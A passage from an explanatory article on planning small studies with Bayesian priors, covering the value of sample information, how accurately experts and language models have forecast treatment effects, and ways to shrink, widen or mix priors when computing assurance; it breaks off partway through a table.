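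4. The value of the study is the average gain from being able to switch:

value = t × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], where z = |m − k| / t

The expression in square brackets is the *unit normal loss integral*. Here z is 0.18, the integral is 0.316 and the value is 0.059 standard deviations per student. Since a gain of 0.2 standard deviations is worth $100, that is about $30 per future student. Using the experts' actual pooled distribution instead of a single bell curve gives $28.

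A larger study is worth more because it can move the updated mean further from the prior mean, as *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information* (2016) derives for the normal case. But the value added by each further increase in sample size shrinks quickly.

| People per arm | Assurance | Standard deviation of belief afterwards | Value per future student |
|---|---|---|---|
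| 10 | 10% | 0.21 | $14 |
| 30 | 22% | 0.17 | $23 |
| 60 | 33% | 0.14 | $28 |
| 120 | 46% | 0.11 | $32 |
| 289 | 61% | 0.08 | $35 |
| Unlimited | 85% | 0 | $38 |

So a study that will probably "fail" delivers about three quarters of the value of knowing the truth. At $250 per participant, the study would cost $30,000 and pay for itself once just over 1,000 students will take one course or the other. Doubling the sample would cost another $30,000 and add about $4 of value per student, so nearly 8,000 students would be needed to justify it. *Optimal sample size determinations from an industry perspective* (2008) describes choosing the sample size that maximizes value minus cost, without fixing error rates.

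A study can also have high assurance but almost no value. If an expert expects an effect of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the training study would have 88% assurance. But the college would choose the new course before the study and almost certainly afterwards too, since only an estimate below −1.1 would bring the updated mean under 0.2.

Putting a dollar value on the outcome is hard. The college can compare test scores with fees, but Manathunga and colleagues point out that in disease surveillance nobody knows in advance how the information will improve health. This is why many planners use interval width instead. The training team can at least ask which results would change somebody's decision, and how likely those results are, before it tries to agree on a dollar value.

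### When readers look only at significance

The $28 figure applies if the college combines the estimate with the prior and acts on the answer. Many readers will use a simpler rule, adopting the course if the result is significant and dropping it if it isn't. This changes the study's value under each expert's prior.

| | Choice without a study | Value if readers use the estimate | Value if readers adopt only after a significant result |
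|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | New course | $5 | −$10 |
| Expert B | Either | $19 | $15 |
| Expert C | Usual course | $15 | $14 |
| Linear pool | New course | $28 | $23 |

If expert A is right, running the study does harm when people read it this way. Her prior gives it a 44% chance of not finding a significant benefit, and the college would then drop a course that probably works. If expert C is right, the same habit costs almost nothing, because the college wouldn't have adopted the course anyway. (The pool's values are higher than any single expert's because their disagreement leaves more for the study to settle.)

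This makes the complaint that underpowered trials mislead people somewhat more precise. They do the most harm when the treatment is already in use, or would be adopted by default, and readers take a non-significant result as proof that it doesn't work. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) adjusts the value of a study in a related way, for cases where practice doesn't follow the evidence.

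Underpowered studies can do damage beyond one decision. Maxwell and colleagues argue that they fill a field with results that seem to contradict each other. If the course truly adds 0.3 and two teams each test it on 120 people, there is a 47% chance that one finds a significant effect and the other doesn't, and reviewers may then look for a cause other than chance. Researchers have little incentive to stop running such studies, because most studies test many hypotheses and at least one is likely to give a significant result. With ten independent outcomes and 19% power for each, the chance of at least one significant result is 88%.

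Selective publication makes this worse. Together, five studies of 120 people each are as informative as one study of 600, but only if journals publish the non-significant ones too.

*Reality is often underpowered* raises a different objection, that small studies are often informative only about effects so large that common sense would have found them, and that readers tend to give their other findings too much weight. A reply to the essay suggests that this depends on the field, since people's intuitions have historically been better about psychology than about medicine. Another commenter sees small samples mainly as a source of hypotheses. A third suggests showing how the data would change several prior beliefs, but warns that this is hard to explain and that the answer will usually still be uncertain.

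Sometimes the objection is right. If everyone already agrees that an effect is close to zero, with a prior standard deviation of 0.03, a study with 60 people per arm would reduce that standard deviation only to 0.0296. We would learn almost nothing from the study, and any significant result would greatly exaggerate the effect. The survey of attractive parents was in roughly this position.

The training study differs because its experts disagree widely and the choice between the courses is close. Altoè and colleagues advise researchers who can't enrol more people to look first for better measurements, then to present the results as descriptive and explain the uncertainty. If the design can't be improved, they say, the researchers might consider not continuing. On the figures here, the team has good reason to continue if enough students will be affected and it commits in advance to publishing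 the estimate and interval whatever the result. Before enrolling anyone, it should also write down which estimates would lead the college to choose each course. Under the pooled prior, the choice changes at an estimate of about 0.19, roughly half the estimate needed for significance.

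## How accurate experts' forecasts of effects have been

The training study's 33% assurance and its value of $28 per student depend on what experts A, B and C believe. Nobody can check the accuracy of their forecasts until the study ends, but researchers have checked thousands of other people's forecasts.

### Optimism and overconfidence

An expert's prior can have the wrong centre or the wrong width. Optimistic experts expect larger benefits than treatments turn out to have, and overconfident experts give ranges that contain the true effect less often than they think. An expert can have one fault without the other. For example, someone who predicts an effect between −0.5 and 1.3 for every new course is optimistic, because the middle of that range is 0.4, but hardly overconfident, because the range is so wide.

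Researchers measure optimism by averaging the difference between forecast and result over many forecasts. They measure overconfidence by *coverage*, the share of results that fall inside the forecasters' ranges. If the experts give 80% ranges, about 80% of the true effects should fall inside them.

Low coverage can have causes other than overconfidence. Suppose expert B's 80% ranges are the right width, but B's forecasts are 0.1 too high on average. The ranges would then contain the true effect only 70% of the time, so B would look overconfident when the actual problem is optimism.

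Sampling error can mislead in the same way. Researchers rarely know the true effect, so they compare forecasts with estimates. Even if B's prior were perfect, only 58% of the estimates from studies with 60 people per arm would fall inside B's 80% range for the true effect. For expert A, whose prior is wider, it would be 68%. Researchers can test forecasts fairly by either asking experts to forecast the estimate or allowing for its standard error.

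The two faults need separate corrections, which change a small study's assurance in opposite directions. Lowering all three experts' medians by 0.1 would cut the training study's assurance from 33% to 22%, whereas doubling their spreads would raise it to 39%.

### A hundred social science projects

The largest record of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post a study and invite others to predict its results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts. Vivalt (2025) counts 1,482 key questions, which gives an average of about 36 forecasts per question. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

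Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the actual effects tended to be larger for questions where the average forecast was higher.

Those two findings are compatible. Suppose five treatments have true effects of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and a forecaster triples each effect. Her forecasts correlate perfectly with the truth but are off by 0.20 on average, while predicting zero every time would be off by only 0.10. Her forecasts would correctly identify the best treatment, but a planner who used them to choose a sample size would enrol a ninth of the people needed.

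This may also explain why Bowen (2022) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*. He analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists had predicted experimental results. The scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often worse. Their forecasts were noisy as well as too high. They also overestimated how often published psychology findings would replicate, which is a concern if the experts being consulted are given a dossier of published findings.

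In the 2026 revision of their paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt use their findings to correct the forecasts, shrinking them and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record. They also show how researchers can use the corrected forecasts to design experiments with more power. The forecasts can help researchers choose which interventions to test and how many people to enrol. A team that chose its sample size using the raw forecasts would tend to enrol too few people.

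If researchers are slower to release disappointing results, the 34 projects without results had smaller effects than the 66 completed ones. Forecasters would then have overestimated effects by more than the completed projects suggest.

### What averaging fixes

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) studied forecasts of a single large experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers each did a simple task under one of 18 treatments, which differed in about one paragraph of the instructions. For example, some workers earned more for each unit of work, and others read a comparison with their peers. Each treatment had about 550 people, so sampling error was small, and most of the difference between a forecast and the measured result was error in the forecast.

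The researchers contacted 314 academic experts and got complete forecasts from 208. They showed the experts the results of three treatments with different pay rates, then asked them to predict the average score in each of the other 15. The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. They were off by 5% of the average score, compared with 8% for a typical expert, and were more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

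On several treatments, most experts' forecasts were closer to the actual effect than the average forecast was. But different experts did well on different treatments, and hardly any did well on all of them.

If errors roughly follow the earlier formula for shared and individual error, the drop from 8% to 5% implies a correlation of about 0.4 between two experts' errors, and the remaining 5% is error that the experts share. The average of three experts would then miss by about 6.2%, and the average of five by about 5.7%. DellaVigna and Pope also found that averaging just five experts gave a large improvement.

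These experts had an easier job than the training team's experts. They were predicting scores under small variations of one task, and they had seen three real results from the same experiment, which showed how strongly workers responded to pay. Experts A, B and C have a dossier about other courses instead. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore closer to the team's best case than to what it should expect.

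The researchers also collected forecasts from undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. All three groups were worse than the experts at predicting the scores, and the online workers were much worse, but all three ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, against 0.83 for the experts' average. The online workers were mostly wrong about the general level of the scores, which shifted all their forecasts by a similar amount and so didn't change the ranking.

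A team choosing between several versions of a course could therefore ask almost anyone with some motivation to rank them. To set a sample size, the team needs an estimate of how large the effect will be. Experts estimate this better than non-experts do, but their estimates are still too high on average.

### Expertise and forecasting skill

Most people would give more weight to a senior expert who has worked on the exact topic. Neither study supports this.

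| Trait of the forecaster | DellaVigna and Pope | DellaVigna and Vivalt |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Better at predicting levels, no better at ranking | More accurate |
| Expert in the particular field | No more accurate | No more accurate |
| Confident | Somewhat more accurate, mainly among non-experts | Less accurate |
| Accurate on other forecasts | More accurate, but the link is weaker among experts | More accurate |

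In the experiment with online workers, full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. PhD students did at least as well as the academics. Having written a paper on the topic of a treatment didn't help. Asked by DellaVigna and Pope to predict who would forecast best, the experts favoured highly cited colleagues and expected PhD students to do worse.

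Academics' advantage in forecasting isn't large either. DellaVigna and Vivalt called it slight in the 2025 version of their paper but left that word out of the revision.

In a year-long tournament, however, teams with expertise in the subject forecast social trends such as political polarisation more accurately than teams without it. On average, the 86 teams of social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models. The finding may not apply to treatment effects, because specialists may know a good deal about a trend's past, while nobody has such a record for the effect of a new course.

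The disagreement about confidence probably comes from how the researchers measured it. DellaVigna and Pope showed everyone the same three results, then asked each person how many of their 15 forecasts would be close to the truth. The platform's forecasters predicted results from many different studies. Because the same people came back, Vivalt and DellaVigna could follow them over time, and Vivalt reports that the negative relationship between confidence and accuracy comes from people who are generally overconfident. When an expert sounds very certain, an interviewer should ask more questions rather than give that expert more weight.

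Past accuracy is the most useful sign of a forecaster's skill, but it takes time to measure. On the platform, people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. DellaVigna and Vivalt call a small, consistently accurate group "superforecasters", a term usually used for people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. A paid panel of repeat forecasters also did better than other users, but other repeat forecasters were no more accurate than average.

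An expert's accuracy on a single test question is a weak substitute for a track record. In DellaVigna and Pope's data, academic experts who were 100 points more accurate on one pay treatment were only 9 points more accurate on the others, compared with about 30 points for non-experts. The researchers could pick out the best fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, whose individual forecasts beat the experts' by 15%, but selecting among the experts in the same way improved accuracy much less. This is another reason for the training team to keep equal weights unless it has a long list of test questions.

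### Why optimism survives bad news

An expert who has read mostly inflated results will be optimistic even if she reasons well. People also seem to learn unevenly from what they read.

Ahrenshop and colleagues asked experts to forecast the results of a field trial and told some of them that a pilot had found no effect. This barely changed their forecasts, which were much too high.

That alone doesn't prove stubbornness, because a small pilot shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. Suppose an expert expects an effect of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a pilot with 15 people per arm then finds an effect of zero. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall only to 0.17.

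But people don't treat encouraging small studies with the same caution. *How Do Policymakers Update* describes how people respond more to good news than to bad and pay little attention to how precise a result is. Vivalt summarises related findings as showing that people overreact to results with wide confidence intervals and underreact to results with narrow ones.

Ignoring differences in how reliable studies are can change a forecast a lot. Suppose an expert expects an effect of 0.10, again with a standard deviation of 0.15, and reads about a study with 60 people per arm that found 0.46, the average significant estimate when the true effect is 0.2. She should give the result a weight of 0.40 and move her forecast to 0.25. If she treats every study as moderately reliable and gives it a weight of 0.65, she moves to 0.33. The problem is worse with pilot programmes run by charities, because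 their estimated effects are often larger and less certain than those of the same programmes at scale.

The training team can't rely on a discouraging line in the dossier to lower its experts' forecasts. It should ask each expert how they interpreted the null results and check whether their forecasts reflect the answer.

### What doctors expected and what trials found

In medicine, the target effects in trial protocols are the closest thing to a large collection of forecasts. In Jansen and colleagues' Dutch sample, 40 of the 50 targets exceeded the observed effect. If targets were equally likely to be too high or too low, about one in 84,000 such samples would have 40 or more that were too high.

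Designers don't always choose a target effect because they expect it, so the amount by which targets exceed observed effects is only a rough guide to how optimistic designers are. But it is a fair measure of how far off other people will be if they use those targets to plan.

There is much less evidence on doctors' ranges. In Williams and colleagues' motor neurone disease elicitation, the true answer fell outside the three specialists' outer limits 14 times out of 30. The specialists were overconfident, although nine of the 14 misses came from one of them.

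Forecasters who get regular feedback can be overconfident too. In the longest-running survey of professional economic forecasters, participants were on average 53% confident in their predictions but were right 23% of the time. This doesn't show that they were optimistic, since economists can be too sure of a recession or a boom.

### Two trials of AI assistance

Two recent trials collected forecasts before anyone had seen the results. The trials are still good tests of the forecasters, although newer systems have long overtaken the 2025 AI tools they studied. The forecasts did not determine the sample size in either trial.

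In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers work on tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 38% to 39%, but developers took 19% longer when they could use it.

The experts expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take about 62 minutes with it, but the trial found that it would take 119. They had the direction wrong, so shrinking their forecasts towards zero would have reduced the error but couldn't have removed it. The developers also wrongly expected to save 24% of their time, and after finishing the work they still believed they had saved 20%.

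In February 2026, METR published an update from a later experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they were no longer willing to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

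The update doesn't make the original forecasts more accurate, because they were about the tools of early 2025. It does show how quickly such a forecast can go out of date. If a treatment changes every few months, the forecasting question should specify which version it is about.

The research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helped novices with biology laboratory work. It randomised 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI, and counted how many completed a core set of tasks. The median forecasts from 77 forecasters were that 12% would do so without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% (5 of 76) without AI and 5.2% (4 of 77) with it.

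The trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimates are imprecise. A 95% interval for the internet-only rate runs from about 3% to 14%, so the forecast of 12% could still have been right. The interval for the AI group runs from about 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The trial is also consistent with AI having doubled the success rate.

The forecasts would have made the trial's statistical power look much higher than it was. These figures use a one-sided 5% test and a normal approximation, which is rough at such low rates.

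| True completion rates, without and with AI | Power |
|---|---|
| 12% and 27%, as forecast | 77% |
| 6.6% and 14.8%, the forecast ratio from the real baseline | 51% |
| 6.6% and 13.2%, a doubling from the real baseline | 39% |

In the second row, the forecasters correctly predict how much AI multiplies the chance of success. Their only error is about how hard the tasks are, and it reduces the trial's power by a third. Anyone who scores forecasts of an effect should therefore also score forecasts of the control group's success rate.

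Superforecasters forecast this trial more accurately than virologists did, which fits the pattern in social science. The virologists knew far more about the laboratory work, but that is different from knowing how often untrained people give up or make mistakes, or how often promising treatments work less well than hoped.

Both groups of forecasters overestimated the benefit, as the platform's users usually do. But two trials are a small sample, and people are more likely to discuss a forecast that failed badly than one that came close.

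### Language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast a study's result from the study plan in minutes, and it costs much less than an expert panel. Its accuracy is hard to measure because, if the published result was in its training data, the model may be reproducing that result instead of predicting it.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) dealt with this by using only papers that first appeared in 2026 and testing each model on papers released after its knowledge cutoff. The models were given the studies' registrations and analysis plans but no web access. For each question, they gave a mean forecast and a range of percentiles.

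Another model wrote 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 studies, nearly all randomised. Of these questions, 5,307 had a matching number in the finished paper, and 1,459 questions from 36 papers passed the remaining checks. The reviewers who judged the matches didn't see the forecasts.

The table covers the newest papers, released since May 2026, on which she could compare all six models. The middle column gives the mean squared error against the reported effects, for 862 questions from 21 papers. The last column subtracts the squared standard errors and covers the 538 questions for which this was possible. The square root of a value in the last column is the typical distance between a forecast and the true effect, in standard deviations of the outcome.

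| Forecast | Mean squared error | Typical error after removing sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.13 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| Zero every time | 0.040 | 0.20 |

All the models forecast more accurately than a rule of always predicting zero, unlike the behavioural scientists in Bowen's study. The oldest model, GPT-5.1, was clearly the least accurate, and the others performed similarly to one another.

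GPT-6 Astra's forecasts also did well compared with ordinary evidence reviews. In an older collection of development studies, Vivalt predicted each study's effect from the others on the same intervention and outcome. Those predictions were off by a median of 0.093 standard deviations, while GPT-6 Astra's forecasts for the new papers were off by a median of 0.053. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ.

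The models show little of the optimism of human forecasters. For the three newest models, reported effects rose by 0.086 to 0.090 when forecasts rose by 0.10. For a human panel whose forecasts were triple the reported effects, the increase would be 0.033.

Most of the models were not overconfident. For five of them, the 80% ranges contained 75% to 83% of the reported effects. GPT-5.1's ranges contained 65%, the only figure too low to be explained by chance. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard a result was to predict.

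Vivalt asked for those ranges to allow for sampling variability, so a planner has to subtract the sampling variance before using them in a design prior, as with an expert's forecast of the estimate. For the training study, a range of −0.10 to 0.50 would leave a prior standard deviation of about 0.15.

The errors also have fat tails. Most forecasts were very close, but the forecasts for a few papers were very far off. If GPT-6 Astra's errors were normally distributed with the same mean squared error, the median absolute error would be about 0.10, almost twice the actual median. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.12 would usually be too wide, but it would be far too narrow for those few papers.

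#### Could the models have known the answers?

A paper's release date doesn't rule out that the models had already seen its results, because researchers often present findings months before releasing a paper. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and excluded any paper for which she found one. She also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none from the 39 papers but recognised some from papers she had already excluded, which shows that early disclosures can reach the models and that the models can sometimes detect this.

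Her best check was to remove the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, which it was most likely to have seen. Even after she removed about half of the papers, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. It is hard to see how leakage could explain that. She can't rule out that some researchers revised their plans after seeing early results, which would leave a hint in the text the models read.

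Forecast errors were generally smaller for studies with longer plans. Vivalt takes this as a reason to write fuller plans, though studies with longer plans may simply be more predictable. Errors for a new course described in half a page will probably be larger than those in the table.

She didn't ask human experts the same questions, so we don't yet know how much better or worse they would have done. DellaVigna and Vivalt used different studies and forecasters.

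#### Simulated participants

Researchers can also have a model play the participants and then compare the simulated arms, instead of asking it for the effect. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared several kinds of simulation with real people in five social science experiments. All five came from published studies, so the risk that the model had seen the results in training is higher than in Vivalt's design.

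In one of the five experiments, the effect on real participants was 0.04 standard deviations and not significant. Simulations built from demographic details gave a significant effect of 0.23. Those built from short personas gave 0.16, and those built from survey answers gave −0.16, also significant. Only the simulations built from long interviews matched the real participants in showing no clear effect.

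A planner who trusted the estimate of 0.23 would enrol about 300 people per arm for 80% power. If the true effect were 0.04, the study would need about 9,800 per arm. A simulated result's statistical significance doesn't show that it is accurate, because simulating more people can make it significant. Its standard error measures only how consistent the model's answers are, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

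The same applies to asking one model repeatedly. In Vivalt's tests, forecasts from two runs of the same request had an average correlation of 0.97, so five runs are far less useful than forecasts from five experts.

#### What a good forecast does to a small study

If a model's forecast of the training course had a typical error of 0.12, it would be more precise than any of the three experts' priors, whose standard deviations run from 0.15 to 0.22. There would also be less left to learn from the study. A prior with the same mean of 0.23 but a standard deviation of 0.12 would reduce the value of the 120-person study from $28 per future student to about $7. The $30,000 study would then need more than 4,000 future students to pay for itself, instead of just over 1,000.

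Vivalt similarly asks whether researchers in her own field, if forecasts are this good, spend too much on studies that only slightly change what everyone expected. She suggests putting more effort into topics where the forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a decision. The training course may be one of them, since expert C is worried about the missing practice sessions, the kind of local detail that a short study plan leaves out.

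## Correcting a prior and testing the design against it

Experts tend to overestimate effects, and their ranges are often too narrow. If the training team has a record of similar forecasts and their results, it can correct both faults with simple arithmetic. Without one, it can still work out how much its plan depends on experts A, B and C being right.

### Shrinking the forecasts

DellaVigna and Vivalt shrink forecasts before using them to design experiments. A simple way to do this is to fit a straight line to past results:

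1. Collect past forecasts for similar treatments, along with the effects that the studies found.
2. Fit the line: result = a + b × forecast.
3. Put each new forecast into the line to get its corrected value.
4. Measure how widely past results scatter around the line, subtract the sampling variance, and use what remains as the prior variance.

If a is 0 and b is 0.5, the three medians fall from 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. If the spreads stay the same, assurance falls from 33% to 19%, and the probability that the course helps falls from 85% to 72%.

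The Social Science Prediction Platform advises researchers to shrink forecasts towards realistic benchmarks, which needn't be zero. With a = 0.06 and b = 0.5, the line leaves a forecast of 0.12 unchanged and moves every other forecast halfway towards 0.12. Assurance is then 25%.

The slope should be estimated from the same kind of forecast as the one the team wants to correct. Suppose a large panel's average forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and the slope is 0.5. An average of only three forecasters contains more individual error. If each person's error has a standard deviation of 0.18, the slope for averages of three is 0.34, so a team that used the panel's slope would shrink its forecasts too little.

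Most teams have no such record for their own experts and must borrow one. Bowen reports average forecasts and results for three sets of behavioural experiments.

| Experiments | Average forecast | Average result | Result as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to encourage exercise (extra gym visits per week) | 2.5 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 22 text messages about flu vaccination (extra vaccinations per 100 people) | 4.5 | 2.1 | 47% |
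| Trials by US "nudge units" (percentage points) | 4.98 | 1.61 | 32% |

Halving the forecasts would have been about right for the text messages and too mild for the other two. These shares compare only the averages, so they aren't slopes, but they suggest that halving isn't an extreme correction. Senior experts' forecasts should be corrected too, since the forecasters with the most experience of nudge trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 points.

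More elaborate corrections may not help. *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of combining forecasts. For forecasts about politics and climate, the main feature that predicted greater accuracy was the use of past outcomes, typically to measure past errors.

### Widening the ranges

If past 80% ranges contained a share c of the results, and errors follow a bell curve, the team should multiply each standard deviation by

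k = 1.28 / Φ⁻¹((1 + c)/2)

where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the centre that an 80% range should cover. If the ranges contained 60% of the results, k is 1.52. If they contained 48%, k is 2. The team should correct the centres and allow for sampling error first, since both affect coverage.

A short record of past forecasts gives only a rough estimate of k. With 20 forecasts and 60% coverage, k ranges from 1.2 to 1.9 when coverage varies by one standard error in either direction.

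Widening a prior can also make it implausible. Doubling expert A's standard deviation raises her probability of an effect above 0.8 from 4% to 18%, though few courses have effects that large. The team can check for this by comparing its prior with the effects found in other trials.

### Comparing the prior with past trials

Van Zwet and colleagues estimated the distribution of the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the true effect divided by the standard error, across Cochrane trials. They couldn't observe true effects, but each trial's estimate divided by its standard error equals this ratio plus random noise with a variance of 1. They fitted a mixture of four bell curves to the observed values, then subtracted 1 from each curve's variance to remove the noise.

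The team can multiply the ratios by the training study's standard error of 0.183 to get effects it can compare with its prior. The table ignores the direction of the effect because the direction in the Cochrane data depends on which treatment the reviewers happened to list first.

| Share of effects below this size | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio, Cochrane trials | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.72 | 3.01 |
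| Equivalent effect in the training study | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Experts' pooled prior | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The probability the experts give to a very large effect is about typical for a trial of this precision. They differ from the Cochrane record mainly in expecting a moderate effect, when small effects are more common.

The Cochrane trials have an average power of 28%, which van Zwet and colleagues compare to assurance. The training study has a 35% chance of a significant result in either direction under the original prior and a 23% chance under the halved one. The Cochrane average lies between these two figures, which is mildly reassuring about both priors.

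This comparison can't help the team choose a sample size. The method assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio is unrelated to the standard error, so it gives an average power of 28% whether the team enrols 60 people per arm or 6,000. To compare sample sizes, the team needs a distribution of effects in fixed units, such as standard deviations of test scores.

The choice of past trials also matters a lot. Phase 3 trials are the large, late trials companies run before seeking drug approval. For those with a placebo control, *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) estimates much larger signal-to-noise ratios, which imply an average power of about 50%. If the training study's estimate were only just significant, at 0.36, it would shrink to 0.31 based on these trials and to about 0.23 based on the full Cochrane record.

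Placebo trials are a poor match for the training study, which compares two real courses. In psychiatry, *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* found that trials comparing two treatments head to head were especially likely to be underpowered, because planners didn't enrol more people to allow for the smaller differences. Publication bias is less of a worry with Cochrane data, which *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* found to be consistent with some bias, but not much.

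Sometimes there is only one relevant study. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) shows that a team can still build a prior from it, but the result depends heavily on how much the team thinks effects vary between studies. If that variation has a standard deviation τ, and the team starts with no opinion about the average effect, then

prior variance = (earlier study's SE)² + 2τ²

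Suppose a similar course raised scores by 0.30 in a study with 100 people per arm. The probability that the new course helps is 97% if τ is 0.05, but 83% if τ is 0.20. One study contains no information about τ, so the team has to take it from other fields or from its experts.

### Mixing in a sceptic

A team can also hedge against its experts by blending their prior with a more cautious one:

f(δ) = (1 − w) × f_experts(δ) + w × f_cautious(δ)

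Statisticians call this a *robust mixture prior* and often use it to borrow data from earlier trials. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) interprets the weight on the informative part, here 1 − w, as the probability that the earlier evidence is relevant to the new effect.

The cautious part can be *sceptical* (centred on no effect and fairly narrow) or *vague* (very wide). For planning, it should be sceptical. Suppose a sceptic expects no effect and gives a 5% chance to a gain above 0.3. Her prior has a standard deviation of 0.18, so it carries as much information as a study with 60 people per arm that estimated an effect of exactly zero. Under her prior, the training study has an assurance of 8%. Mixing her prior into the team's with a weight of 20% lowers the team's assurance from 33% to 28%, and a weight of 50% lowers it to 21%.

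A vague component with a standard deviation of 1 has an assurance of 36%. Adding it with a weight of 20% raises the team's assurance to 34%, so it offers no protection at the planning stage.

Vague components can also fail in the analysis. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) warns that a very wide component can leave the informative prior with most of the weight even when the data strongly contradict it. Suppose the team gives expert B's prior 80% of the weight and a vague prior centred on zero 20%, and the study then finds an effect of −0.5. Bayes' rule updates the weights according to how well each prior predicted that result.

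| Standard deviation of the vague part | Expert B's weight after the study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 95% |

The vaguest prior spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts every particular result badly, even worse than expert B does. A common remedy is to make the vague part carry about as much information as one person's data, but the answer then depends strongly on where that part is centred.

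Software settings need checking for the same reason. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes a package that covers elicitation, pooling and these corrections. In one example, giving a vague component 20% of the weight raises the standard deviation of a response-rate prior from 0.10 to 0.456. The vague component must therefore have a standard deviation of about 1, but no distribution between 0 and 1 can have one above 0.5.

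Zheng and colleagues apply the discount separately to each expert. The team records how much it doubts that each expert's opinion applies to the new trial, and more doubt widens that expert's prior and reduces its weight. This is useful if expert A has only taught a different kind of student. But their formula combines the experts as if their errors were independent. With equal weights and no doubts, the combined prior for A, B and C would have a standard deviation of 0.12, half that of the linear pool. This prior is too narrow because all three experts read the same dossier.

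### A table of assurance

The team can't know exactly which correction is right, so it should calculate assurance for several. In this table, all three experts' medians and spreads are multiplied by the same factors.

| | Spreads halved | Spreads as given | Spreads doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians as given | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| Medians halved | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| Medians quartered | 8% | 13% | 24% |

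Halving the medians and doubling the spreads gives 29%, close to the original 33%, but lowers the probability that the course helps from 85% to 62%. The team should report that probability beside each entry.

No entry reaches 40%, so a funder who wants a significant result shouldn't pay for this study under any of these priors. The case for running it to inform the college's decision is stronger. The next table assumes, as before, that a gain of 0.2 is just worth the extra $100 per student.

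| People per arm | Assurance, original medians | Assurance, halved medians | Value per future student, original medians | Value per future student, halved medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 19% | $28 | $15 |
| 120 | 46% | 28% | $32 | $18 |
| 289 | 61% | 41% | $35 | $21 |

With the halved medians, the 120-person study is still worth its $30,000 cost if 2,000 future students will take one of the courses. Doubling its size would pay off only with roughly 9,000 future students. So the small study can still help the college decide, but it can't prove that the course works. The team could also get the precision of 120 people per arm without enrolling anyone else, by testing everyone at the start and adjusting for those scores, if they have a correlation of about 0.7 with the final ones.

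With the halved medians, the college should also choose the new course only if the experiment's estimate is above about 0.27, instead of 0.19.

A trial that has to be large for other reasons can meet, or nearly meet, its target even under a very pessimistic prior. The SPEEDY stroke trial needs 2,600 to 4,300 patients anyway to get enough data on treatment times. According to *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance*, it will therefore probably reach its 90% target for clot removals under expert 2's prior and under the average of the two experts' priors, which requires 3,150 patients. It should come fairly close under expert 1's prior, which requires 4,800.

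### Planning with one prior and analysing with another

The design prior and the analysis prior can differ. A sponsor is deciding whether to spend its own money on a trial, so it can reasonably plan with its own beliefs. But it has to use the results to persuade people who may not share those beliefs.

Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, argued that trial organisers already use outside evidence informally when they choose a sample size or decide whether to stop. Statisticians following them often analyse a trial with both a sceptical prior and an *enthusiastic* one, centred on a worthwhile benefit. If the analysis favours the treatment even under the sceptical prior, the result should convince almost anyone. There is little reason to continue the trial if a worthwhile benefit looks unlikely even under the enthusiastic prior.

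In the table below, the enthusiast expects a gain of 0.3 and puts the chance of harm at 5%. "Success" means the 95% interval lies above zero. The chance of success comes from the experts' pooled design prior, whatever prior the analysis uses.

| Analysis prior | Estimate needed for success | Chance of success | Chance of success if the course does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional test) | 0.36 | 33% | 2.5% |
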